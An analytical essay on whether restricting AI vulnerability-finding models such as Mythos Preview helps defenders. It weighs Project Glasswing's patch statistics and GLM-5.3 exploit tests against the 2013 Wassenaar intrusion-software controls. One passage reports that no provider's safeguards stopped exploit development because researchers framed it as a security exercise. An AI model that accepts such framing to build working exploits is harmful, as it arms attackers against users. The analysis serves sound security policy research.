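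Publication helps defenders if it brings more people to work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and the solution can be distributed easily. Software flaws generally meet all three conditions. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Publishing a voice-cloning model helps defenders much less, because people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore concluded that publication is more likely to do net harm in AI research than in computer security.

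A model that finds software flaws falls between these cases. Defenders can patch the flaws it finds, so early access helps them more than it would with a voice-cloning model. But each patch removes only one flaw, and the model can keep finding others. Defenders who fix everything Mythos Preview has reported are still exposed to any flaws it missed that a later substitute finds, and to flaws in code they have written since.

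The two frameworks also treat competitors differently. Commey counts a rival's release as one way attackers get a substitute, which weakens the case for restriction. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ignore the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same work and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Otherwise every laboratory could justify a release by pointing to the others. If a company can't influence its rivals, their releases limit what its own restriction can achieve. A government or a group of companies acting together can change λS, so it shouldn't treat the present rate as fixed.

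## What defenders and attackers did with the time

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders turn access into working protection. Project Glasswing is the nearest thing to a test of this. Its first partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, which can write comparable exploits, at the end of August. That gave defenders a little under five months. Their work is documented in public reports and fixes, but there is much less evidence of what attackers did during and after this period.

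### Where the repairs pile up

After a model finds a flaw, someone has to reproduce it to confirm it is real and then report it to the maintainers, who write and release a fix. Users are safe only once they install the fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software through most of these stages.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
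| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 1,862 went through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. Some of those 3,225 are probably false alarms.

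The outside firms had reviewed about one in six candidate flaws, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not had the capacity to report many flaws it knows are real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the company's bottleneck.

The maintainers have a growing backlog too. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to dashboard figures preserved in a mailing-list message (Openwall, 2026). From then until 2 November, it reported about 21 more flaws a day and learned of about three more patches a day. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

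Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, since its policy gives maintainers 90 days and most of its reports were recent. It also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them. But it accepted that its reports were adding to the load on an overworked system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

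Timing explained much less by November, because the 90 days had run out in August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% would still have had no known patch. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic later removed duplicate reports from its totals.

### Two counts of the same ledger

The security company VulnCheck has published the best-known criticism of these results. It used Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 findings, most with their details hidden until the private repair period ends. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that 217 were marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Another 4,866 were with maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The rest were duplicates,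 withdrawn findings and 193 that Anthropic had not yet reported.

Anthropic's figure of 629 patches is almost three times as high. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, attributes the difference to definitions. Anthropic counts every reported flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, whereas VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed". KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of its article. However, the two counts give almost the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic, so maintainers have fixed somewhere between 4% and 12% of them.

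VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise in duplicates in the ledger, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. It took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise therefore doesn't measure how easily outsiders, including attackers, find the same flaws. It does support VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers, since Anthropic had already reported many of these duplicates.

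VulnCheck also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were real. That rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers who receive unchecked reports can see very different results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered by his November account, 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were real but of low severity, and 9 still awaited a decision. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many reports arrive from all sources.

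Automatic repair would help defenders if it were reliable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT‑5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking anything else, and both models had a low success rate. Many patches blocked only some of the known exploits, or passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. These results suggest that patches for serious vulnerabilities will need skilled reviewers for some time, though six difficult cases can't show how well the models patch simple ones.

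### Partners with their own code, and Firefox

The dashboard omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, and this work may be the larger part of Glasswing. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their software. Anthropic gave the example of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic and had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

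These are counts of flaws found. Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed, though it mentioned that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. In September, Fasano and colleagues credited Glasswing with giving defenders a head start, but they also cited the number of flaws found.

A company can repair its own code much faster than Anthropic can get thousands of flaws fixed in other people's code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, so these customers did not need a restricted one. Many of them may have had old and fairly obvious flaws, but the comparison suggests that lack of access to Mythos Preview was not the main thing delaying repairs.

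Firefox is the best-documented success. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. By comparison, the 680 open-source projects that received Anthropic's reports made 629 fixes in total. Mozilla had its own harness and a large team, and it distributes the browser itself, so its developers could confirm a flaw, fix it and send out the update without waiting for another organisation. A volunteer who maintains a small library has none of these advantages, and a fix may have to pass through many other products before it reaches users.

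The number of flaws Microsoft fixes has grown even more. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), the company fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and it attributed the volume to language models. The count doesn't separate out the flaws Microsoft could have found with a public model.

The number of vulnerabilities recorded across all software has also risen sharply. The usual measure is the number of CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November, and Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* put the number of recorded flaws above 100,000 by mid-November.

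VulnCheck could trace only 442 of the CVEs, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. This count probably understates the contribution of Anthropic's models, because partners don't have to say how they found a flaw in their own software. VulnCheck accepts that AI is effective at finding vulnerabilities, but says its usefulness for this extends well beyond any single frontier model.

### The warnings, and Lambert's reply

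In April, Anthropic and two commentators warned of serious harm if attackers got a model like Mythos Preview. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, with attackers holding zero-day exploits for almost all software.

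Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding flaws, after which every ransomware group could find and weaponise them cheaply. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up attacks and making them more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such capabilities out of attackers' hands.

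Nathan Lambert thought much of this was exaggerated. In his April Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had conceded that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares about open models, because the risk was less hypothetical. By the autumn he was more confident. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that security incidents would have increased, but that this would have looked like existing trends speeding up.

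Lambert rightly treated the warnings about open weights as predictions that events could refute. But he inferred what would have happened in April from what happened in September, and defenders had spent the months between fixing software. An attacker who downloaded Mythos Preview in April could have used the flaws that Mozilla had yet to fix in Firefox 150. If those repairs helped to keep September quiet, the calm is partly a result of the restriction and can't show that the restriction was unnecessary.

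A month is also a short time. Attackers have to learn what a new model can do, build tools around it and choose targets, and victims may not discover an intrusion for months. Suppose half of the attacks a model makes possible become public within six months, with the same share of the remaining attacks becoming public each month. Only about 11% would be public after one month, so even a serious increase in attacks could be hard to see at first.

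### Black October

Within weeks, in late October, people began calling a run of critical vulnerability disclosures "Black October." The disclosures included PHP2Shell and vulnerabilities in GitLab, a platform where companies store and build their code. The Wall Street Journal reported that teams responding to security emergencies were under strain. Then hackers stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

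On 30 October Lambert largely stood by his claim, though he wrote that he was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" was a poor description for anyone who had not expected a period of turbulence. He wrote that the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new era of instability without predicting catastrophe. He wrote that the disruption had so far been confined to organisations that run large digital products, and he regarded the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working.

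This revision makes his position harder to refute, because an expensive but manageable upheaval could still involve a lot of harm. Such an upheaval is close to the chaos Mowshowitz predicted, which Lambert considered one of the more reasonable warnings. They now disagree mostly about how bad the disruption will get and who will suffer from it.

The October disclosures don't settle that disagreement, because they count published flaws rather than attacks. When defenders search harder, they find and publish more flaws, so the count can rise while software is getting safer. The timing can also mislead, because under a 90-day policy, a flaw that a defender reported in July might become public in October. It would then look like a consequence of GLM-5.3, even though the defender found it before the model's weights were available.

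The Binance theft is also weak evidence about open-weight models. Lambert noted that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of such thefts. According to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026), the attackers worked for a state with its own experts. Binance reported after its investigation that they had prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews, and had hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal observed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was Binance's own and that no other step needed AI.

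### A free model against a well-defended browser

Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox, published the day before Lambert's revision, is better evidence of what attackers could do. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) notes that the model successfully attacked all six Firefox releases current between 17 September and 26 October. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that users could have lost files, saved passwords and the cookies that keep them logged in just by visiting a malicious web page.

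The fastest attack took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably pay far more than $1,000 for the first exploit, though further exploits would be cheap. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and an attacker could just as easily describe it that way.

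Mozilla had been using Mythos Preview for months by then and had fixed many flaws, but this did not prevent these attacks. The attacks exploited the delay between when a fix is published and when users receive it. Those on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished vulnerability, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Early access can remove many flaws and still leave a browser vulnerable to the next model. Firefox now ships updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough when an exploit takes less than two days to develop.

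Similar attempts on Google's Chrome also cost about $100,000 but failed. The researchers don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

The test shows that, by October, a capability Anthropic had treated as too dangerous for general release was available to anyone with a moderate budget. It does not show how many attackers have used that capability or whether it has caused harm. An attacker still has to bring people to the malicious page, and Lambert cited the Firefox exploit as an example of how many things have to go right before anyone gets hurt.

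### What counts of attacks can show

The usual measure of attackers' use of vulnerabilities is the share of recorded ones that someone has exploited. According to Clubic, this share stayed near 1.4% in 2026 while the total number recorded more than doubled. That implies the number exploited roughly doubled too. At 1.4%, 100,000 vulnerabilities include 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 in a year with under 50,000. If AI had only added minor flaws that attackers ignored, the share should have fallen by about half.

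That increase does not measure how much more damage attackers did, because a flaw counts once whether criminals use it against one company or ten thousand. Better monitoring could also raise the number, and attackers may have had more published flaws to choose from, most of which defenders had found.

Attackers have exploited a smaller share of the flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck found that they had exploited 2 of the 442, or 0.45%, whereas a rate of 1.4% would give about six. One of the two was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and let someone without an account read a site's database. VulnCheck took the low rate as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that Glasswing was working, since private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers learn about them. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

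Investigators can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model. A victim may recover malicious code and records of network traffic, but these don't normally identify the tool used to write the code. The developer of a closed model may have a record of the attacker's requests, but no such record exists when the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Stamos was referring to this when he warned that ransomware groups would leave no traces for law enforcement.

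The cases that AI companies uncover are therefore a biased sample. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argued that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. If he is right, companies will mostly catch careless attackers and will see little of the serious use of models like GLM-5.3.

For the same reason, the lack of visible harm after GPT‑5.5's general release is weak evidence of what happens when attackers can use an equally good model in private. Ordinary users got GPT‑5.5 with safeguards and monitoring. This weakens a favourite argument of the sceptics, who, Epoch AI reported in June, pointed out that GPT‑5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that OpenAI still released it generally.

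Saxe also suggested that the danger might be smaller than it seems, because skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation with traditional methods and so need AI less than defenders, who are losing. He added that AI tools for deceiving people had been widely available for years without transforming how attackers work. If he is right, attackers may have the capability and still cause little extra harm for some time.

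### Telling a successful restriction from an overstated danger

A summer with few attacks could mean that the restriction worked, that it only postponed the harm, or that the danger was never very large. These explanations predict different outcomes only after attackers have an equivalent model. At that point, the most informative comparison is between software that defenders repaired early and similar software that they did not.

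| Explanation | Before a free equivalent | Afterwards, software repaired early | Afterwards, similar software not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders used the head start well | Few new attacks | Few new attacks | Many new attacks |
| Restriction only postponed the harm | Few new attacks | Many new attacks | Many new attacks |
| The danger was overstated | Few new attacks | Few new attacks | Few new attacks |

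A fair comparison would be difficult. Anthropic chose its partners because their software was important, and most of them have large security teams, so their products might have held up better anyway. Comparing how much attacks on each group increased after August, rather than how many each suffered, would help. Attackers might also move from repaired products to neglected ones, which would make the head start look more valuable than it was overall.

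For a sharper test, researchers could run GLM-5.3 on the April versions of programs to see how many of Mythos Preview's discoveries it can find and exploit without seeing the fixes. Attackers could have found the flaws it identifies with a free model by the autumn if nobody had repaired them. Many machines still run old versions of the software. If criminals break into those machines through such flaws while updated machines stay safe, the early repairs probably prevented attacks. If criminals don't use the flaws even against outdated machines, the danger was probably overstated.

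An attacker may learn of a flaw only from its fix. Early discovery would then harm people who have not installed the patch, if break-ins begin soon after it appears. To tell whether this happened, researchers would need to know when someone first found each flaw, when its fix became public and when the attacks began. Anthropic's ledger will help with the first date, because it contains a dated fingerprint of each finding that outsiders can check once the details are public. Partners that fix their own products without announcing it leave no comparable record.

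## The 2013 controls on intrusion software and their effect on security research

The fourth premise of the argument for restriction is that a rule can separate attack from defence. Governments tried to write such a rule in December 2013, when 41 states agreed to control exports of the software behind commercial spyware. The controls depended mainly on what a product's maker had designed it to do, whereas OpenAI's access programme starts from who is asking. The negotiators wanted to keep spyware away from repressive governments without hindering security research, but many researchers concluded that the rules covered their work, and some acted on that belief.

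### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

States adopted the 2013 controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *An Umbrella in a Hurricane* (Pyetranker, 2015) traces the group back to CoCom, the body through which Western countries kept military technology from the Soviet bloc. After the Cold War, 33 countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in CoCom's place.

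An export control requires exporters to apply for a licence, which the government can grant or refuse. Emailing a file or technical instructions to someone abroad can count as an export, just like shipping a machine.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement change its control lists by consensus, usually at a meeting each December, but the changes have legal force only once members write them into national law. The European Union copies the dual-use list into an annex of a regulation that binds all its member states, though each state makes its own licensing decisions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security adds the new items to its Commerce Control List.

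*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) emphasises how much discretion the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves its members. Members of its predecessor, CoCom, could veto one another's exports, but Wassenaar's members can't. Each member also decides for itself what the agreed words mean, so the same product can need a licence in one country and not in another.

Security researchers had reason to distrust this system. In the late 1990s, the Wassenaar list restricted strong encryption, which protects ordinary users as well as criminals and armies. The European Union dropped those controls between its members in 2000, and the United States soon relaxed its rules for exports to them. Pyetranker cites this as evidence that export controls don't work well on software.

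### Spyware in Libya and Bahrain

After the Arab uprisings began in late 2010, repressive governments were found to have surveillance products from Europe and North America. *Data, Interrupted* (Maurer and Diamond, 2015) reports that France and Britain in particular were criticized for allowing such exports, and that each eventually proposed an addition to the Wassenaar list.

France's proposal followed the discovery that a French company had supplied internet monitoring equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015). Britain was more concerned with spyware for individual devices, such as FinFisher from the British-German company Gamma International. FinFisher had allegedly been used against 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers, activists and politicians.

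The French entry caused little argument because it covers a narrow class of systems. A system needs a licence only if it analyses traffic on a national-scale network, extracts and indexes the content, searches it for particular people and maps their relationships. US officials expected only five or six systems to meet all these conditions.

The British entry was harder to write because defenders also make the kind of tools it targeted. Britain had called them "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)", according to *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* (Omanovic, 2013).

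### What the definition covers

The states settled on the term "intrusion software". A program has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. Its maker must have "specially designed or modified" it to escape monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as the sandbox around a web page. It must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program normally runs "in order to allow the execution of externally provided instructions". In short:

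intrusion software = (evades monitoring or defeats protection) and (extracts or alters data, or makes a program run outside instructions)

FinFisher meets both conditions, but so does a researcher's exploit that escapes a browser's sandbox and runs a harmless test command. The definition doesn't mention consent or harm, though it excludes some products by name, including debuggers, which programmers use to watch a program run step by step, and software for tracking lost devices.

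Exporting intrusion software does not itself require a licence. The states instead controlled the products and knowledge around it.

| List entry | What it controls |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed for those purposes |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software |

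"Technology" here means technical information, such as designs and instructions. Other entries cover the software and technology needed to make or use the controlled products.

The Wassenaar list also has general exemptions for software that is in the public domain, meaning that anyone may pass it on, and for software that shops sell to the public without much technical support. Technology in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt too. A researcher can therefore publish instructions for an attack without a licence, but might need one to send them privately to a colleague abroad.

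### Four tests of the wording

FinFisher includes a program that hides on a victim's device, tools to install it, for instance through a fake website or a false software update, and a console for sending commands and collecting data. The hidden program is intrusion software and needs no licence by itself. The console needs one because its only purpose is to communicate with intrusion software, and the installation tools need one too. The hidden program is of little use without them, so the control covers the product Britain wanted to restrict.

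Penetration-testing tools, which let a security team attack a network with its owner's permission, are a harder case. They often generate and deliver exploits, and entry 4.D.4 describes that function, whoever the customer is. The free version of Metasploit, a well-known framework for producing exploits, falls under the public-domain exemption, but a company that sells a similar tool only to selected clients may need a licence. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, an early analysis of the new entries, left the status of these commercial products as the main open question. Scanners that only look for known flaws, such as Nessus, seemed to fall outside the controls.

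A researcher who sends an exploit to a software maker abroad is exporting intrusion software, which the list doesn't control. But the maker usually wants an explanation too, and if it shows how to make the exploit work reliably, it might count as technology for developing intrusion software under entry 4.E.1.c. The public-domain exemption doesn't apply, because the researcher keeps the information private until the maker has fixed the flaw. The wording is therefore least clear about private reports, which let makers fix flaws before attackers learn of them.

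An ordinary debugger is outside the controls because the definition of intrusion software excludes it and it isn't specially designed to produce such software. An automatic updater should be outside them too, because although it delivers code and changes what a computer runs, it isn't specially designed to deliver intrusion software. The legal site Just Security doubted that this distinction would work in practice, since much the same code can install spyware or any other package. The Wassenaar text gave no general definition of "specially designed".

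Some experts thought the definition covered common defensive software. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* that it covered Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a program's normal operation so that developers can monitor or repair it while it runs. They reasoned that Detours fits the definition because it changes the standard execution path. Their argument omits the definition's other condition, that the software evade monitoring or defeat a protection. A tool that openly repairs a program with the owner's permission need not do either. Their argument is stronger for security tools that must get around a protection to work.

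### The American proposal of 2015

The European Union applied the new entries as originally worded from January 2015. The United States usually takes about six months to adopt Wassenaar changes, but it did not publish even a draft for comment until 20 May 2015. That draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It also set out how officials would treat licence applications.

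| Export | How officials would treat the application |
|---|---|
| To a US company or its subsidiary, outside countries of particular concern | Favourably |
| To a contractually bound business partner in certain friendly countries | Favourably |
| To the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada or New Zealand | Favourably |
| To anyone else | Case by case, considering national security, foreign policy and human rights |
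| Any product that has or supports rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities | Presumption of refusal |

The presumption of refusal alarmed researchers because defenders also study zero-days and rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine), and commercial penetration-testing tools may include them. Officials could also ask an applicant for the source code behind the controlled functions, so getting a licence might have required a researcher to show the US government how an unpatched flaw worked.

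The draft also went beyond the Wassenaar text. It withdrew the exemption for mass-market software, partly because the bureau believed that most of these products were already subject to encryption controls. Its introduction stated that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", which was work that many readers did for a living.

The bureau responded to the alarm in June by publishing a list of frequently asked questions. *Wassenaar Arrangement FAQ published*, a discussion on a forum for researchers who report flaws for payment, quotes the bureau's assurance that exporting exploit samples would not require a licence. According to the security blog RCE Security, information about a flaw and its causes would also be exempt, but technical data for creating an exploit that reliably defeats protections and extracts information would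 be controlled.

These answers were hard to reconcile with each other. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, pointed out that one answer allowed a researcher to send a software maker a working demonstration of an attack, while another controlled information on preparing an exploit for delivery. A good demonstration can contain that information. Lawfare's *Proposed U.S. Export Controls* also found the officials' assurances hard to reconcile with the text of the draft. Bratus (2015) told the bureau that its answers had not narrowed or clarified the rule.

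By the end of July 2015, the bureau had received hundreds of comments and dropped the draft, promising to write another, so the 2013 controls on intrusion software did not take effect in the United States that year. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to the industry in 2016 that the government would not implement the controls and would seek changes to the Wassenaar list. Wassenaar members amended the list in 2017, and a new US rule followed in 2021.

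### Who changed their behaviour

VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits to governments, was among the first to react to the 2013 controls. It announced that it would sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries, security consultant James Gannon reported on the Internet Governance Project's blog. VUPEN considered its exploits subject to the controls, but it didn't explain why, though Privacy International wrote several times to ask.

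VUPEN did change its behaviour, but this is weak evidence that the controls harmed defensive research. VUPEN did not find flaws in order to get them fixed, and keeping its exploits from unapproved governments was close to what the controls' supporters wanted. Accounts also conflict on whether it left France. The news site Threatpost reported that VUPEN had announced a move to Singapore in November 2014, while Maurer and Diamond still described its relocation as a rumour a year later.

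The best-known case from academic research involves Grant Willcox, who studied ethical hacking at the University of Northumbria in England. For his dissertation, he tested EMET, a free Microsoft toolkit that makes flaws in Windows programs harder to exploit. He adapted three published exploits to bypass EMET, and one of them defeated all its protections on a fully patched computer. He published the dissertation in 2015 without the pages describing the exploits.

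The university had its own reasons for withholding the missing pages, although news reports linked their absence to Wassenaar. According to iTnews' *Researcher withholds exploit details over export control concerns*, Willcox's supervisor and second marker worried that someone would use the exploits against companies. The ethics board then prohibited publication, and Willcox could have lost his degree by ignoring it. Publishing the exploits openly would not have broken the export rules, which exempt material in the public domain.

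The controls had more influence on Willcox's decision not to share the exploits privately. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) reports that he considered giving them only to responsible researchers and companies, but believed he would need a licence to share them with anyone outside Britain, including experts on EMET who could have commented on his work. He planned to offer the code to British security consultancies instead.

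Willcox was probably wrong about the exploits themselves, since British officials held that the controls did not restrict vulnerability research. He had asked the tax and customs authority, but it sent him to another department without answering. Neither he nor the university took legal advice, whereas a large company could have paid a lawyer to settle the question.

The controls also caused trouble for a large company, Hewlett-Packard (HP), whose Zero Day Initiative normally sponsored Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into popular products for prize money. The initiative buys the flaws they use and immediately reports them to the products' makers. In September 2015 the organiser, Dragos Ruiu (2015), announced in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* that HP would not take part in that November's mobile-device contest in Tokyo because of how Japan had implemented the controls.

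In a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, HP confirmed that it had pulled its sponsorship because of "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses". In the contest, a researcher might hand an exploit and its explanation to HP's staff in Japan, who would send both to a manufacturer in another country the same day. Jewel Timpe, a research manager at HP, told Threatpost that the company had found no quick and easy way to do this without risking a violation.

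HP's withdrawal is the clearest documented case of the controls disrupting defensive work, because HP decided after consulting its lawyers and the contest existed to get flaws fixed. But the disruption was limited. Ruiu planned to hold the contest anyway and looked for other sponsors. HP had sponsored the Vancouver contest that spring, although its organisers had warned entrants to take legal advice, and both HP and Ruiu found Canada's rules much clearer than Japan's. The Zero Day Initiative ran the mobile contest in Tokyo in November 2017, for which *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced more than $500,000 in prizes. The Wassenaar states did not amend the controls until the following month, so the 2013 wording did not make such a contest impossible.

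HP's withdrawal could also have helped attackers. Zerodium, which bought zero-days and sold information about them to governments and large firms, offered to buy the flaws the contestants had found. Unlike the Zero Day Initiative, it did not commit to getting them patched. Maurer and Diamond report the offer but not whether anyone accepted it.

Another company, Netragard, stopped buying and selling exploits in 2015. The immediate cause was the revelation that it had sold a zero-day to Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker with clients in Sudan and Uzbekistan. Netragard's chief executive also criticised Wassenaar in the announcement, but the controls were at most a minor cause of the decision.

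None of these cases involved a prosecution or a refused licence. VUPEN, Willcox and HP all acted on what they thought the law might require. Threatpost described Willcox's dissertation as one of the few publicly reported casualties. The effect may have been small, but a researcher who decides not to email a colleague abroad leaves no public record, so we can't tell from the known cases how common such decisions were.

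### Forecasts that nobody could test

Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, predicted that the American draft would force the company to request thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licences. Google has engineers in many countries who discuss software flaws in emails, bug trackers, chat messages and meetings, and each discussion might need a licence if it could contain controlled technology.

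The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that an application form takes 58 minutes to complete. At that rate, 10,000 applications would take about 9,700 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. Engineers' wait for permission to discuss a flaw could have mattered more than the paperwork, because users remain exposed in the meantime.

Google's estimate depended on reading the draft much more broadly than the bureau did. The bureau had stated that information about a flaw and its causes was not controlled, and Google replied that such information sometimes could be. The bureau also expected to issue broad licences that might each have covered many exchanges. It dropped the draft, so we don't know how many licences Google would have needed. The estimate is good evidence that a major defender found the rule unworkable as written, but it does not measure actual harm.

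Ruiu said HP had spent a million dollars on legal research, but HP would not confirm the figure. The money would have paid for finding out what the rules meant, and HP still withdrew afterwards.

Other predictions concerned the power a vague rule gives officials. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher, argued in *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015) that researchers often carry exploits across borders and could all become lawbreakers. He imagined an intelligence service offering a researcher an export permit if it could use his exploits for three months before he reported the flaws. Governments could apply such pressure without prosecuting anyone. None of the documented cases involves such an offer, but a researcher who accepted one would be unlikely to say so.

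Dullien's title also repeats the most common misreading of the 2013 text, that exploits themselves were controlled. The states defined exploits as intrusion software but didn't add them to the list of controlled items. The lawyer Jennifer Granick first read the text similarly in *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More*, and the later article in Just Security took account of the negotiators' correction. The misreading was more understandable for the American draft, which mentioned zero-day exploits and exploitation research directly.

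### The drafters' defence

The negotiators replied that their critics had confused the definition of intrusion software with the controls. British officials told Privacy International that they had deliberately left the software itself uncontrolled to protect research. Controlling it would have stopped antivirus companies from exchanging samples of malicious code, and might also have required a licence from anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop.

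The same officials said that reporting a flaw never required a licence, even if nobody had reported it before, and that a zero-day exploit did not need one merely because someone could use it in spyware. American officials similarly assured Privacy International that a US researcher could present an exploit at a conference in Germany without a licence.

Privacy International had campaigned for controls on spyware, but it opposed controls on exploits, which it considered harmful to research and impossible to enforce. It also warned that the American draft had sidelined exemptions in the Wassenaar text. In its formal comments to the bureau, it asked for licences to be required only for well-defined surveillance technologies, with explicit protection for research.

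The defence is convincing about exploits, because the list plainly controls the tools around intrusion software and not the software itself. It is less convincing about the technology entry. Officials promised in letters and guidance that a researcher could always report a flaw, but one government's interpretation did not bind another, so HP had to follow Japanese rules whatever British officials had intended.

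Britain published guidance for exporters in 2015. iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls* reports that the guidance exempted demonstrations that only open the Windows calculator, a common way to prove that an exploit works. Researchers still objected that the controls would hinder their work.

Privacy International had also offered reassurance that prosecutors could decide not to pursue a technical breach. Dullien saw that discretion as part of the danger, because officials could use it to reward researchers who cooperated with them. A researcher needs to know that an email is legal before sending it, and a prosecutor's likely leniency doesn't provide that certainty.

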